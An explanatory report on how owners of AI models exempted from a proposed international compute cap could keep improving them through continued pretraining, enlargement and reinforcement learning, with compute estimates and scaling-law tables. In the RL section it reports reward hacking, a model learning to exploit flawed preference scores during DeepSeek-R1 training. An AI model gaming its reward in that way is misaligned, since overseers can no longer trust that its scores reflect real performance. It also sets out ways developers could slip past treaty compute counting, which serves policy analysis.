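# Continued training of grandfathered AI models under a compute cap

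## Compute caps and the exemption for models that already exist

A compute cap forbids training an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Several groups have drafted international agreements around such a cap, hoping to halt AI development before it produces systems that people cannot control. The cap would apply from a cutoff date, and most proposals would let earlier models stay in use even if their training exceeded the cap. Models exempted in this way are called grandfathered models. But training has no natural end, so the owner of a grandfathered model can keep training it, and a model that starts above the cap and then improves may gain abilities that the drafters meant to prevent.

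No international compute cap is in force as of December 2026, though calls to slow frontier AI grew through the second half of the year. In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools for a deliberate slowdown (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He has since delayed the pretraining of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), but he still considers an outright halt "infeasible and undesirable".

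### Training compute

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, each a short word or part of one, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the text better. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. The model's training compute is the total number of these operations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

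A short formula gives a good estimate for the main stage of training:

C = 6ND

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter about once per token, in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to change the parameters takes about twice as many operations, which brings the total to about 6 per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) that trains on 10 trillion tokens (10^13) therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

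Some well-known models of 2025 are near that size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. According to the paper, sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would need two years of continuous work to reach 10^24 FLOP. At the same rate per chip, a thousand would need about twelve days.

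Drafters must also decide how to count operations, because chips can calculate with longer or shorter numbers and are faster with shorter ones. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns against building superhuman AI, count each operation as at least one FLOP, and as more than one if it uses long numbers. Switching to shorter numbers then doesn't reduce a developer's counted compute.

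Training begins with pretraining, which usually uses the most compute. The model learns to predict large amounts of data, and the result is called the base model. All later training is post-training. It includes fine-tuning on a smaller set of chosen examples and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes RL in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants. In continued pretraining, a developer uses the pretraining method again to train an existing model on another large amount of data. In distillation, the developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student gains some of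 the teacher's ability. The student may be much smaller than the teacher.

### Why the limit is on compute

People who propose compute caps worry about what the trained model can do, and most of them would rather limit that directly. But nobody can say with confidence what a model will be able to do until it exists, and MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* points out that by then it may be too late to contain it. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and an outside inspector can check it by monitoring the chips. Compute also tracks capability reasonably well and cost very closely. A developer is unlikely to break a compute rule by accident, but might learn only in testing that it had broken a capability rule.

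Compute is only a rough guide to capability, however, because better methods and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year, and adds that newer data suggest a much faster fall. Even at the threefold rate, a developer who needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP for some ability would need only 10^24 two years later. A fixed cap would therefore allow more capable models every year. To address this, MIRI proposes restricting research on training methods as well, and letting the agreement's technical body lower the cap.

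*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), written for the Existential Risk Observatory, explains that lowering the cap also makes violations harder to detect, because they take less compute and can be housed in smaller buildings. Satellites reliably spot data centres of roughly 10,000 H100-class chips or more, mainly by their cooling equipment. A hundred such chips fit in a shipping container with no distinctive outward sign.

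MIRI also concedes that researchers have studied the relation between compute and capability fairly well for pretraining, but know much less about how much capability each FLOP adds in post-training. Compute is therefore weakest as a proxy for capability when applied to grandfathered models, because post-training is one of the main ways their owners could spend more compute on them.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable, rather than setting a maximum size per model, with an auditor to verify the figures. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year. A model's age should matter little under such a rule, since work to improve an old model and work to build a new one would presumably count toward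 the same limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a base model predicts unseen text. Kaplan pointed out in reply that this measure does not depend on the RL stage. A limit on loss alone would therefore miss whatever an owner added to an old model by RL.

### How high the proposed caps are

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements or for ways of verifying them. Four of the eight forbid training above a set level of compute. One is the MIRI draft, and the others, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. Three of the four also set a lower level, above which a developer needs a licence or must accept monitoring.

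| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |

The strictest and loosest caps differ by a factor of a thousand, and a lower cap means more existing models need an exemption. Scher and colleagues set their cap low, partly as a buffer against algorithmic progress. It is slightly below the compute used to train near-frontier models of August 2025 such as DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10^24 FLOP) and, according to MIRI, far below that of the frontier models of the time. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models that already exceeded that cap in mid-2025, all of which would need an exemption to stay in use.

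The exemption matters much less under a cap of 10^27 FLOP. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10^26 FLOP. According to backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, the company has clarified that this figure includes post-training. Another commenter there noted that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more. A model at 10^26 would need no exemption under a 10^27 cap. Its owner could add nine times its original compute before reaching the cap, without doing anything the drafters had ruled out. backslashN took the disclosure as bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, which seems right for the higher caps because they would leave most of these models untouched. The exemption is therefore mainly a problem for low caps,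 which are also the ones that would stop some training.

### Why drafters exempt existing models

The most obvious reason to exempt existing models is that people use them. MIRI wants its agreement to preserve access to current AI applications while stopping progress towards more dangerous ones, and few governments would sign a treaty that switched off tools that much of the world uses daily.

A ban would not work for some models anyway. Several developers publish their models' weights (the trained parameters) for anyone to download, and no authority can recall copies from private machines around the world. Scher and colleagues accept that a treaty cannot stop people from using such a model, but argue that it can stop them from modifying it heavily, because that takes a lot of chips. Their draft therefore pairs the exemption with a separate, lower limit on later training.

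To enforce a ban on using old models, inspectors would have to monitor what chips do when they run models. Scher and colleagues consider such controls more invasive than controls on training and would prefer to avoid them.

The exemption assumes that existing models are safe enough to leave alone. When MIRI proposed its thresholds, it said it believed that the frontier models of the day were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. Scher and colleagues write that once somebody has trained a model that could do catastrophic harm simply by running, a cap on training comes too late and governments must control use as well. The assumption looks weaker at the end of 2026 than it did in 2025. An Axios column, republished in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), cites reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released.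 Those models would qualify for the exemption too, because MIRI's summary says it covers models "created before the agreement" and does not require that the developer had released them.

### What the exemption leaves open

Suppose a cap of 10^24 FLOP comes into force. The model from the worked example, which was trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, is exempt and stays in use. Its owner then trains it on another 1.5 trillion tokens, using 9 × 10^23 FLOP. This run is lawful if the cap covers only new training runs and counts each one separately. After ten such runs, the model has received a total of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, fifteen times the cap, although each new run was under it. A competitor who started from nothing after the cutoff could not lawfully have built even the original model.

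The opposite reading, in which the limit applies to all the compute a model has ever received, is no easier. The exempt model was over that limit before the cap existed, so its owner may not add a single FLOP to it, even to remove a dangerous behaviour or update its knowledge. Many rules are possible between these two readings, and the drafters' choice depends on what they want the cap to achieve. MIRI distinguishes the aim of preventing anybody from ever training a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, from the aim of keeping AI from advancing past the present frontier at all, which might appeal to somebody whose main worry is unemployment. Some improvement in exempt models is tolerable under the first aim, provided that it stops well short of the danger, but any real improvement in the best exempt model defeats the second. MIRI's main concern is superintelligence, but because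 nobody knows how far off the danger lies, it recommends keeping new models below the present frontier as a precaution. On that view, upgrading an exempt model reduces a safety margin of unknown size.

How serious the gap is depends first on how much capability an owner can gain from added compute, meaning compute spent on a grandfathered model after the cutoff. If further training soon stopped helping, the exemption would be nearly harmless even in a badly drafted treaty. The gain may differ between continued pretraining and RL. Distillation has to be assessed separately, because it leaves the old model unchanged and transfers its abilities to a new one, whose training compute may fall well under the cap.

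How to count compute is a legal question that technical facts alone can't settle. A rule has to specify whether compute from successive training runs is added together, whether compute used before the cutoff counts toward the total, and how much additional compute, if any, the owner may use. Depending on these choices, two rules with the same FLOP limit can permit very different amounts of training.

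The exemption also gives developers who expect a cap a reason to train the largest model they can before the cutoff. Any model finished in time will stay lawful, and latecomers will never be allowed to match it from scratch. The resulting rush would speed up the development that the cap is supposed to slow. The incentive is stronger if developers expect to be able to keep improving the model afterwards. A tight limit on compute for further training would weaken the incentive, but the head start would remain.

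## Continued pretraining and enlargement of an existing model

The most direct way to use added compute is to continue pretraining. Neither the owner nor anyone else who has downloaded the weights needs a new method to do this. Developers routinely continue pretraining when they collect new data, because it takes much less compute than starting again. How much a grandfathered model would gain depends largely on its size and on how much text it has already been trained on.

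### How training resumes

A setting called the learning rate controls how far each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually raise the rate quickly at the start and then lower it gradually, often to a tenth of its peak, so that the parameters settle. If a finished model continues training at this low final rate, it learns slowly from new data.

To continue training a model, the developer raises the learning rate again, often to its original peak, and then lowers it a second time over the new run. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, found that a model needs both steps to learn as much as it can from new data. The speed of the rise hardly mattered. After 50 billion tokens, models whose rate rose over 2% of the run were about as good as models that started at the peak.

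A high learning rate also causes new training to overwrite some of what the model learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is replay, mixing some of the old data into the new. On a fixed compute budget, however, every old token takes the place of a new one.

A developer can avoid raising the learning rate by saving a copy of the model before the rate falls and resuming from that copy. Ibrahim and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek did this in 2024, when it trained its V2 model on a further 6 trillion tokens to improve its coding. An intermediate copy that nobody ever used may therefore be the most useful thing for the owner of a grandfathered model to have exempted. A treaty would have to say whether the exemption covers such copies.

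The developer also chooses the new data, which can include more recent text, another language, images, or a much larger share of computer code than the original training data had. Mixing these together helps. Ibrahim and colleagues got poor results when they trained a model on one kind of text after another.

### What a controlled comparison found

Ibrahim and colleagues measured how much performance a developer loses by updating an old model instead of training a new one on all the data. They trained a model of about 10 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens from the Pile, an English dataset from 2020, and then on 300 billion tokens from SlimPajama, a newer English dataset with similar sources. For comparison, they trained another model of the same size from scratch on both datasets together. The table gives the final pretraining loss on each dataset, where lower is better.

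| Training | Loss on old data | Loss on new data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old data only | 1.75 | 2.24 | 1.99 |
| Old data, then new data | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| Old data, then new data with 5% replay | 1.79 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| Both together from scratch | 1.72 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

Without replay, the model got worse on the old data by as much as it improved on the new. With 5% replay, it came within 0.02 of the model trained from scratch, and the update took half as much compute as full retraining.

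Continued pretraining is harder when the new data is in a different language. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained a smaller model, with 405 million parameters, on the Pile and then on 200 billion tokens of German. Its loss on the Pile rose from 2.17 to 3.56. When 25% of the data in the second stage was replayed from the Pile, the loss rose only to 2.33, and the average loss over both languages was 1.75, the same as with full retraining.

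A developer can split a model's training in two, with a cutoff date in between, and end up with almost the same model. This result comes from fairly small models trained on modest amounts of text, and it concerns average loss, which can hide damage to particular abilities. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites recent work in which later training also weakened models' ability to follow instructions and handle several languages.

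Methods have improved since. According to *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Kotha and Liang found in 2026 that replaying general text can also help a model learn the new subject, reducing the specialist data it needs by up to about half. *When to Review* (2026) introduces a scheduler that chooses which old examples to repeat, based on spaced repetition in human study, because random replay uses compute on material the model still retains. However, replay doesn't remove every disadvantage of introducing specialist data late. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* also reports that models did better when specialist data was included early in pretraining, regardless of how much replay was used later.

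### DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2.5

Two large models from 2025 and 2026 show how much compute developers use in this way. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. The model uses only a minority of its parameters for any given token, so the N in C = 6ND should be the number of those parameters, called active parameters.

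DeepSeek made V3.1 from the base model of V3. In the model card, DeepSeek lists two phases of further training on long documents, one of 630 billion tokens and one of 209 billion, for a total of 839 billion. The model has 37 billion active parameters, so the added compute is 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 8.39 × 10^11, or about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. This formula leaves out the work of relating each token to the ones before it, which grows with document length, so the true figure is higher. MIRI puts V3's original training at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so DeepSeek added roughly 6%.

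The Chinese developer Moonshot AI went much further with Kimi K2, a text model with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, that had already been trained on 15 trillion tokens. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Kimi Team describes taking a copy from near the end of K2's pretraining and training it on another 15 trillion tokens of text and images, then on 700 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality material. Kimi's announcement calls this continued pretraining, although it used about as many tokens as the original pretraining.

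| | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 32 billion |
| Original pretraining | about 3 × 10^24 FLOP | about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Added tokens | 839 billion | 15.7 trillion |
| Added compute | about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP | about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Added share of original | about 6% | about 105% |

Under MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP, V3 and K2 would need an exemption. DeepSeek's additional training would fit under the cap as a single run, but it is nearly twice the 10^23 FLOP that the MIRI draft would allow for later training. Moonshot's additional training is three times the cap, though under a per-run limit the company could have split it into four lawful runs.

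It is hard to tell how much either model gained from continued pretraining alone, because both developers also redid the post-training. V3.1 solved 66.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, compared with 45.4% for the March 2025 version of V3. But DeepSeek credits post-training for the improvement in using tools and acting as an agent, and says it did the extra pretraining so that the model could handle longer documents.

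Moonshot's K2 worked only with text, while K2.5 also accepts images and video. K2.5 scores 78.5% on MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions with pictures, close to the 79.5% of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A model can't learn to use images from better text training, so the image data must have contributed. No measure of loss on text would have shown this change. On text, the gains over Moonshot's earlier reasoning version of K2 were mostly small, such as 82.6% to 85.0% on the coding test LiveCodeBench. The largest gain, from 23.9% to 31.5%, was on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general test.

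The Kimi Team also tested when to introduce images, using smaller runs with fixed totals of text and images. Including images from the beginning worked best, but waiting until 80% of the way through lowered scores by only a few points (from 43.8 to 39.0 in visual reasoning, for example). An owner who adds a new kind of data late should therefore expect a somewhat worse but still useful result.

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model made by further pretraining K2.5 on a mix of mostly code, so the same weights have now been through three rounds of pretraining. The third round was meant to prepare the model for reinforcement learning (RL). To check that this worked, the developers gave a smaller model three different amounts of the same code training, and found that the versions that predicted code better also did better after RL. Part of the gain from continued pretraining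 may therefore appear only after a later stage of training.

### What a scaling law predicts

The two cases can't show what would happen if an owner added ten times the original compute. For that, the best available tool is a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who in 2022 trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. It is often called the Chinchilla law, after one of their models:

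L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the pretraining loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each correct next token. When the loss falls by 0.01, the model gives the correct token about 1% more probability on average. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since text can't be predicted perfectly. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by having seen only D tokens.

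Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original results from a published chart and found that the first team's fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected version is:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

An example is a grandfathered model with 290 billion parameters, all of them active, that has been trained on 5.8 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 2.9 × 10^11 × 5.8 × 10^12, or about 10^25 FLOP. The size penalty is 0.050 and the data penalty is 0.045, which gives a loss of 1.912. Training on each further token takes 1.74 × 10^12 FLOP, so the owner's compute budget determines how many more tokens the model can be trained on.

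| Added compute | Added tokens | Data penalty | Loss | Total fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.0447 | 1.912 | none |
| 10^23 FLOP | 57 billion | 0.0445 | 1.911 | 0.0002 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 5.7 trillion | 0.0347 | 1.902 | 0.010 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 57 trillion | 0.0187 | 1.886 | 0.026 |
| No limit | no limit | 0 | 1.867 | 0.045 |

The smallest addition, 1% more text than the model had already seen, barely lowers the loss, and the drop from 1.912 to 1.911 is mostly rounding. The research group Epoch AI made a similar point about OpenAI's GPT-4o in a joint post with writers from Google DeepMind. The reasoning model o1, which Epoch AI believes OpenAI built on GPT-4o, probably took less than a tenth as much additional compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that performance would barely have changed if OpenAI had spent that compute on more pretraining instead. In the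 formula, 10% more text lowers the example model's loss by only 0.0015.

Adding more compute lowers the loss further, but each FLOP has less effect than the one before. The first 10^25 FLOP lowers the loss by 0.010, and the next 9 × 10^25 lowers it by another 0.016. This is because more training reduces only the data penalty. The size penalty stays at 0.050 while the model has 290 billion parameters, so no amount of text can bring the loss below 1.867. Someone training from scratch would avoid this limit by using a larger model for a larger budget, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

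The small numbers in the last column do not prove that continued pretraining is harmless. An owner who adds 10^26 FLOP to a model of the 10^25 class reaches a loss of 1.886. By the same formula, a new model of the best size for its budget would need about 6 × 10^25 FLOP to reach that loss. The owner has therefore wasted some of the added compute, but the model now matches one trained with six times as much compute as the original. Adding only 10^25 FLOP wastes very little, since the total of 2 × 10^25 FLOP gives the same result as a new model trained with about 1.9 × 10^25.

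These figures are illustrative, and no single one should carry much weight. Hoffmann and colleagues' models had at most about 16 billion parameters and saw at most 500 billion tokens, so the last addition applies the formula to more than a hundred times the largest amount of text it was fitted on. The figures also depend heavily on the coefficients. With the original, less accurate ones, adding 10^26 FLOP would lower the loss by 0.047 rather than 0.026.

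Researchers still use the Chinchilla form widely, and *Ambiguous Fits* (October 2026) keeps its fitting method as the main case. That paper's subject, however, is how hard such fits are to determine precisely. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula that predicted larger runs better in most of its comparisons. In one comparison, where the predictions went far beyond the fitted runs, the Chinchilla form's error was about six times as large, while in another the two were nearly level. The general shape, in which returns shrink while N is fixed, is safer to rely on than any particular entry in the table.

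The formula also assumes that all the text is new and of the same kind. Adding 10^26 FLOP would take 57 trillion new tokens, nearly four times what Moonshot used for K2.5. An owner who ran out would have to repeat old text, which would presumably improve the model less. But the owner could also use better data than was available the first time, and would then get better results than those in the table.

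A further assumption is that a token seen in a second round of training is worth as much as one seen in the first. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, tested this in more than 450 runs. They pretrained small models on D1 tokens of general web text, trained them on D2 tokens of code or mathematics, and measured the loss on the second subject. This formula fitted best:

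L = A × D1^(−a1) × D2^(−a2 + a3 × log D1) + E

More initial training gives the model a better start, through the first power of D1. But D1 also appears in the exponent of D2, so the more text the model was trained on in the first round, the more slowly its loss falls in the second. Grandfathered models under a low cap would be among the most heavily trained in existence, so on this evidence further pretraining would help them least per token.

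*EvoLM* (2025) similarly found that, in models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, the benefit of more general pretraining shrank rapidly beyond about 80 to 160 tokens per parameter. Before Moonshot doubled Kimi K2's training, the model had seen about 470 tokens per active parameter, well above that range, but only about 14 per total parameter, well below it. Nobody has established which ratio matters for models of this type, so it is unclear whether the extra training was wasteful. Moonshot's decision to train on a second 15 trillion tokens is some evidence that its engineers expected a worthwhile return, but they also wanted to add images, which may have been reason enough.

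### Enlarging the model

If the number of parameters limits what further training can achieve, the owner can add more, which is known as model growth or model expansion. The owner copies parts of the trained network, inserts the copies into it, and resumes pretraining. The larger model starts with most of what the original had learned. If the expansion is done carefully, it initially gives the same outputs as the original.

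*Beyond Sunk Costs* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes how to enlarge mixture-of-experts models that have already finished training. A language model passes text through a series of layers, and one way to enlarge it is to copy those layers. Earlier researchers usually stacked a second copy of the whole series on top of the first. Wang and colleagues instead placed each copy directly after its original. In a trained model, the weights tend to grow larger from the early layers to the late ones, and stacking breaks this pattern by putting an early layer straight after a late one. When they enlarged a model from 3 to 6 billion parameters, their method gave lower loss and higher accuracy than stacking. The advantage appeared once the original model had received about as much training as the Chinchilla law recommends for its size.

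The other option is to add experts. Wang and colleagues doubled the number of experts in each layer by copying the existing ones, and doubled the number that the router picks for each token. They changed the copies at random, by about 1% of the normal variation in the weights, because exact copies would receive identical adjustments and never learn different things. That change alone raised accuracy by roughly 1% compared with exact copies, but too much randomness did harm.

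In their largest experiment, Wang and colleagues combined both methods to grow a model from 17 to 70 billion parameters, using a dataset of a trillion tokens. Its average accuracy was 10.6% higher than that of a 70-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with the same additional compute, which had no earlier training to build on. When both approaches used the same total compute, including the small model's training, enlargement did as well as training from scratch or slightly better.

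Enlargement therefore mainly preserves the value of compute that the owner has already used. On this evidence, it would save little or nothing under a rule that counts cumulative compute. Under a rule that counts only compute added after the cutoff, none of the earlier compute counts toward the cap. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, treat enlargement as a way around compute thresholds and recommend that regulators assume it saves between 20% and 76% of the compute. They caution that such estimates rest on experiments that were not designed to measure the saving.

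It is less clear whether a heavily trained model makes a good base. Wang and colleagues found that, after a fixed amount of further training, enlarged models performed better when more compute had gone into the original. Liew and Kato found that heavy initial training slowed the later progress of enlarged models even more than it did in continued pretraining. They also tested stacking, the method that Wang and colleagues found worse for well-trained models. The slower progress is compatible with Wang and colleagues' result, because in Liew and Kato's formula the better start outweighs it as long as the second round of training is not too long. A very long second round could cancel the advantage. An owner with a modest budget for added compute would therefore probably do well to enlarge the most heavily trained model available, while one with an enormous budget might do better to start again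 if the cap allowed it.

For the example model, doubling the parameters to 580 billion lowers the size penalty from 0.050 to 0.039, and the lowest reachable loss from 1.867 to 1.856. Training on each token then takes twice as much compute, so the same budget covers half as many tokens. The Chinchilla law doesn't cover enlarged models, but it can give rough bounds if the tokens from before the enlargement are counted in full for one bound and not at all for the other.

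| Added compute | Loss at original size | Loss after doubling, old tokens count in full | Loss after doubling, old tokens count for nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 1.902 | 1.895 | 1.914 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1.886 | 1.880 | 1.881 |

With 10^25 FLOP of extra training, enlargement might help or might leave the model worse than before. With 10^26, it is the better choice even on the pessimistic assumption. Enlargement is therefore most valuable when the rule allows a lot of extra compute or sets no limit, and an owner could then repeat it whenever the size penalty dominates again. A treaty that exempts a model without fixing its number of parameters would leave this option open.

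## Large-scale reinforcement learning on an existing model

Continued pretraining improves a heavily trained model only slowly. Reinforcement learning (RL) has given developers much larger gains for much less compute. To attempt RL, the owner of a grandfathered model needs little more than the weights, a set of hard questions and a reliable way to score the answers.

### The RL loop

In RL, the model writes its own training material. The best-documented large example is DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. The company built it on the base model of V3, the same base it later trained further to make V3.1. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The training program picks a question with a known answer and has the model attempt it 16 times. It scores each attempt automatically, comparing the final number with the right one in mathematics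 and running the code against a set of tests in programming. It then changes the weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

"Better" here means better than the other attempts at the same question. If r is the score of one attempt, its advantage is:

A = (r − average score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program adjusts the model to make the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, giving each right attempt about three times the weight of each wrong one. If all 16 attempts are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

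The loop therefore needs a model that already succeeds now and then. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has about a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* likewise argues that RL works much better on strong base models because they earn rewards more often at the start. Grandfathered models under a low cap would include the strongest base models in existence.

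The program also limits how much a single update can change the model, and it penalises drift from a reference copy. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. The penalty stabilised training but did not keep the final model close to the original.

### Counting the compute

For a model with N active parameters, the 6N operations that pretraining takes per token split into about 2N for the prediction and 4N for the weight changes. An RL run has to write the attempts first, which costs another 2N per token. If the model generates G tokens and the program trains on T of them, the total is roughly:

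C = 2N × G + 6N × T

When the program trains on everything the model writes, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. But developers often discard much of the generated text. The model learns nothing from a question if its attempts are all right or all wrong, and a developer may keep only the best few attempts at the other questions.

| Share of generated tokens used for training | Generation, per token written | Weight updates, per token written | Generation's share of the total |
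|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2N | 6N | 25% |
| 50% | 2N | 3N | 40% |
| 25% | 2N | 1.5N | 57% |
| 10% | 2N | 0.6N | 77% |

A rule that counted only the operations spent on changing weights would miss more than three-quarters of the run in the last row.

Even the top row makes such a rule look more effective than it is. To calculate the drift penalty, the program has to pass each attempt through the reference copy, which takes 2N per token. Scoring the attempts with another model takes more compute still. DeepSeek used simple rules to score mathematics and code, but it scored helpfulness with a reward model of the same architecture as R1, which would add about another 2N. The total is then 12N per token, and weight updates account for half of it.

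Long answers further increase the compute needed for generation. For V3's design, Epoch AI estimates about 4N per generated token, double the usual figure, when answers average 4,000 tokens.

RL generally takes more chip time per operation than pretraining. During RL, the model writes its answers one token at a time, and the chips sit idle for much of that time while data arrives from memory. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that RL uses only 5–20% of a chip's peak speed, against 15–35% for pretraining. An RL run would therefore look larger relative to pretraining if an inspector tracked chip-hours instead of FLOP.

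The text a model generates during RL also gives it very little to learn from. A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit of information, however long the answer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that training on long chains of reasoning gains less than one bit per 10,000 tokens generated. Pretraining, by contrast, corrects the model at every token. RL's large gains are therefore surprising, and they suggest that a small amount of well-aimed feedback improves a strong model far more than spending the same compute on more text.

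Generation is awkward for a treaty to handle because it looks the same as ordinary use. A grandfathered model may lawfully answer questions. If its owner saved those answers, scored them and trained on the best, a compute count limited to training would include only the last step. The owner could even have customers pay for the generation. Scher and colleagues would rather not monitor how chips run exempt models, so generation would be hard to detect under their approach.

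### What DeepSeek-R1 gained

DeepSeek first ran RL directly on the V3 base model, with no human-written examples of reasoning, and called the result R1-Zero. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of many answers to each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek made R1 with a longer process that alternated RL with fine-tuning on chosen examples. The table compares both models with the finished V3, which came from the same base model and had only ordinary post-training.

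| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming rating) | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.5% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

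RL helped most where a program could check the answer. It hardly changed general knowledge, which the model had presumably learned in pretraining. Software repair improved only a little, and Guo and colleagues say they had applied little RL to it because each attempt took so long to evaluate. That obstacle proved temporary, as V3.1 reached 66.0% on the same test seven months later.

Some of the gain comes from longer answers. During training, R1-Zero's reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the training did not explicitly reward length. After about 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both the length and the accuracy of the answers jumped. The improved model therefore also needs more compute to run. A cap on training compute does not limit this use, and an owner with plenty of chips could easily supply the extra compute.

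Large-scale RL works less well when scores are unreliable, because a model trained against a flawed score learns to exploit the flaw. Researchers call this reward hacking. R1's final RL stage lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used scores from its preference models only in the last 400, because longer training against them led to reward hacking. Guo and colleagues consider large-scale RL an open problem for tasks such as writing.

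### What DeepSeek-R1 cost

Published estimates of R1's compute differ by a large factor. Epoch AI made the best-known one soon after the release, when DeepSeek had not yet disclosed how many attempts the model wrote per step. It took the figure from an earlier DeepSeek project, 1,024 questions with 64 attempts each, and multiplied:

8,000 steps × 65,536 attempts × 4,000 tokens × 37 billion parameters × 8 FLOP ≈ 6 × 10^23 FLOP

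That would be about a fifth of the compute used to pretrain V3. Epoch AI named the number of attempts as its biggest uncertainty. In their fuller account, Guo and colleagues report 32 questions per step with 16 attempts each, or 512 attempts per step, over 10,400 steps. With the other figures unchanged, the same calculation gives about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly a hundredth of the first estimate. This is probably too low, because answers grew well beyond 4,000 tokens late in the run.

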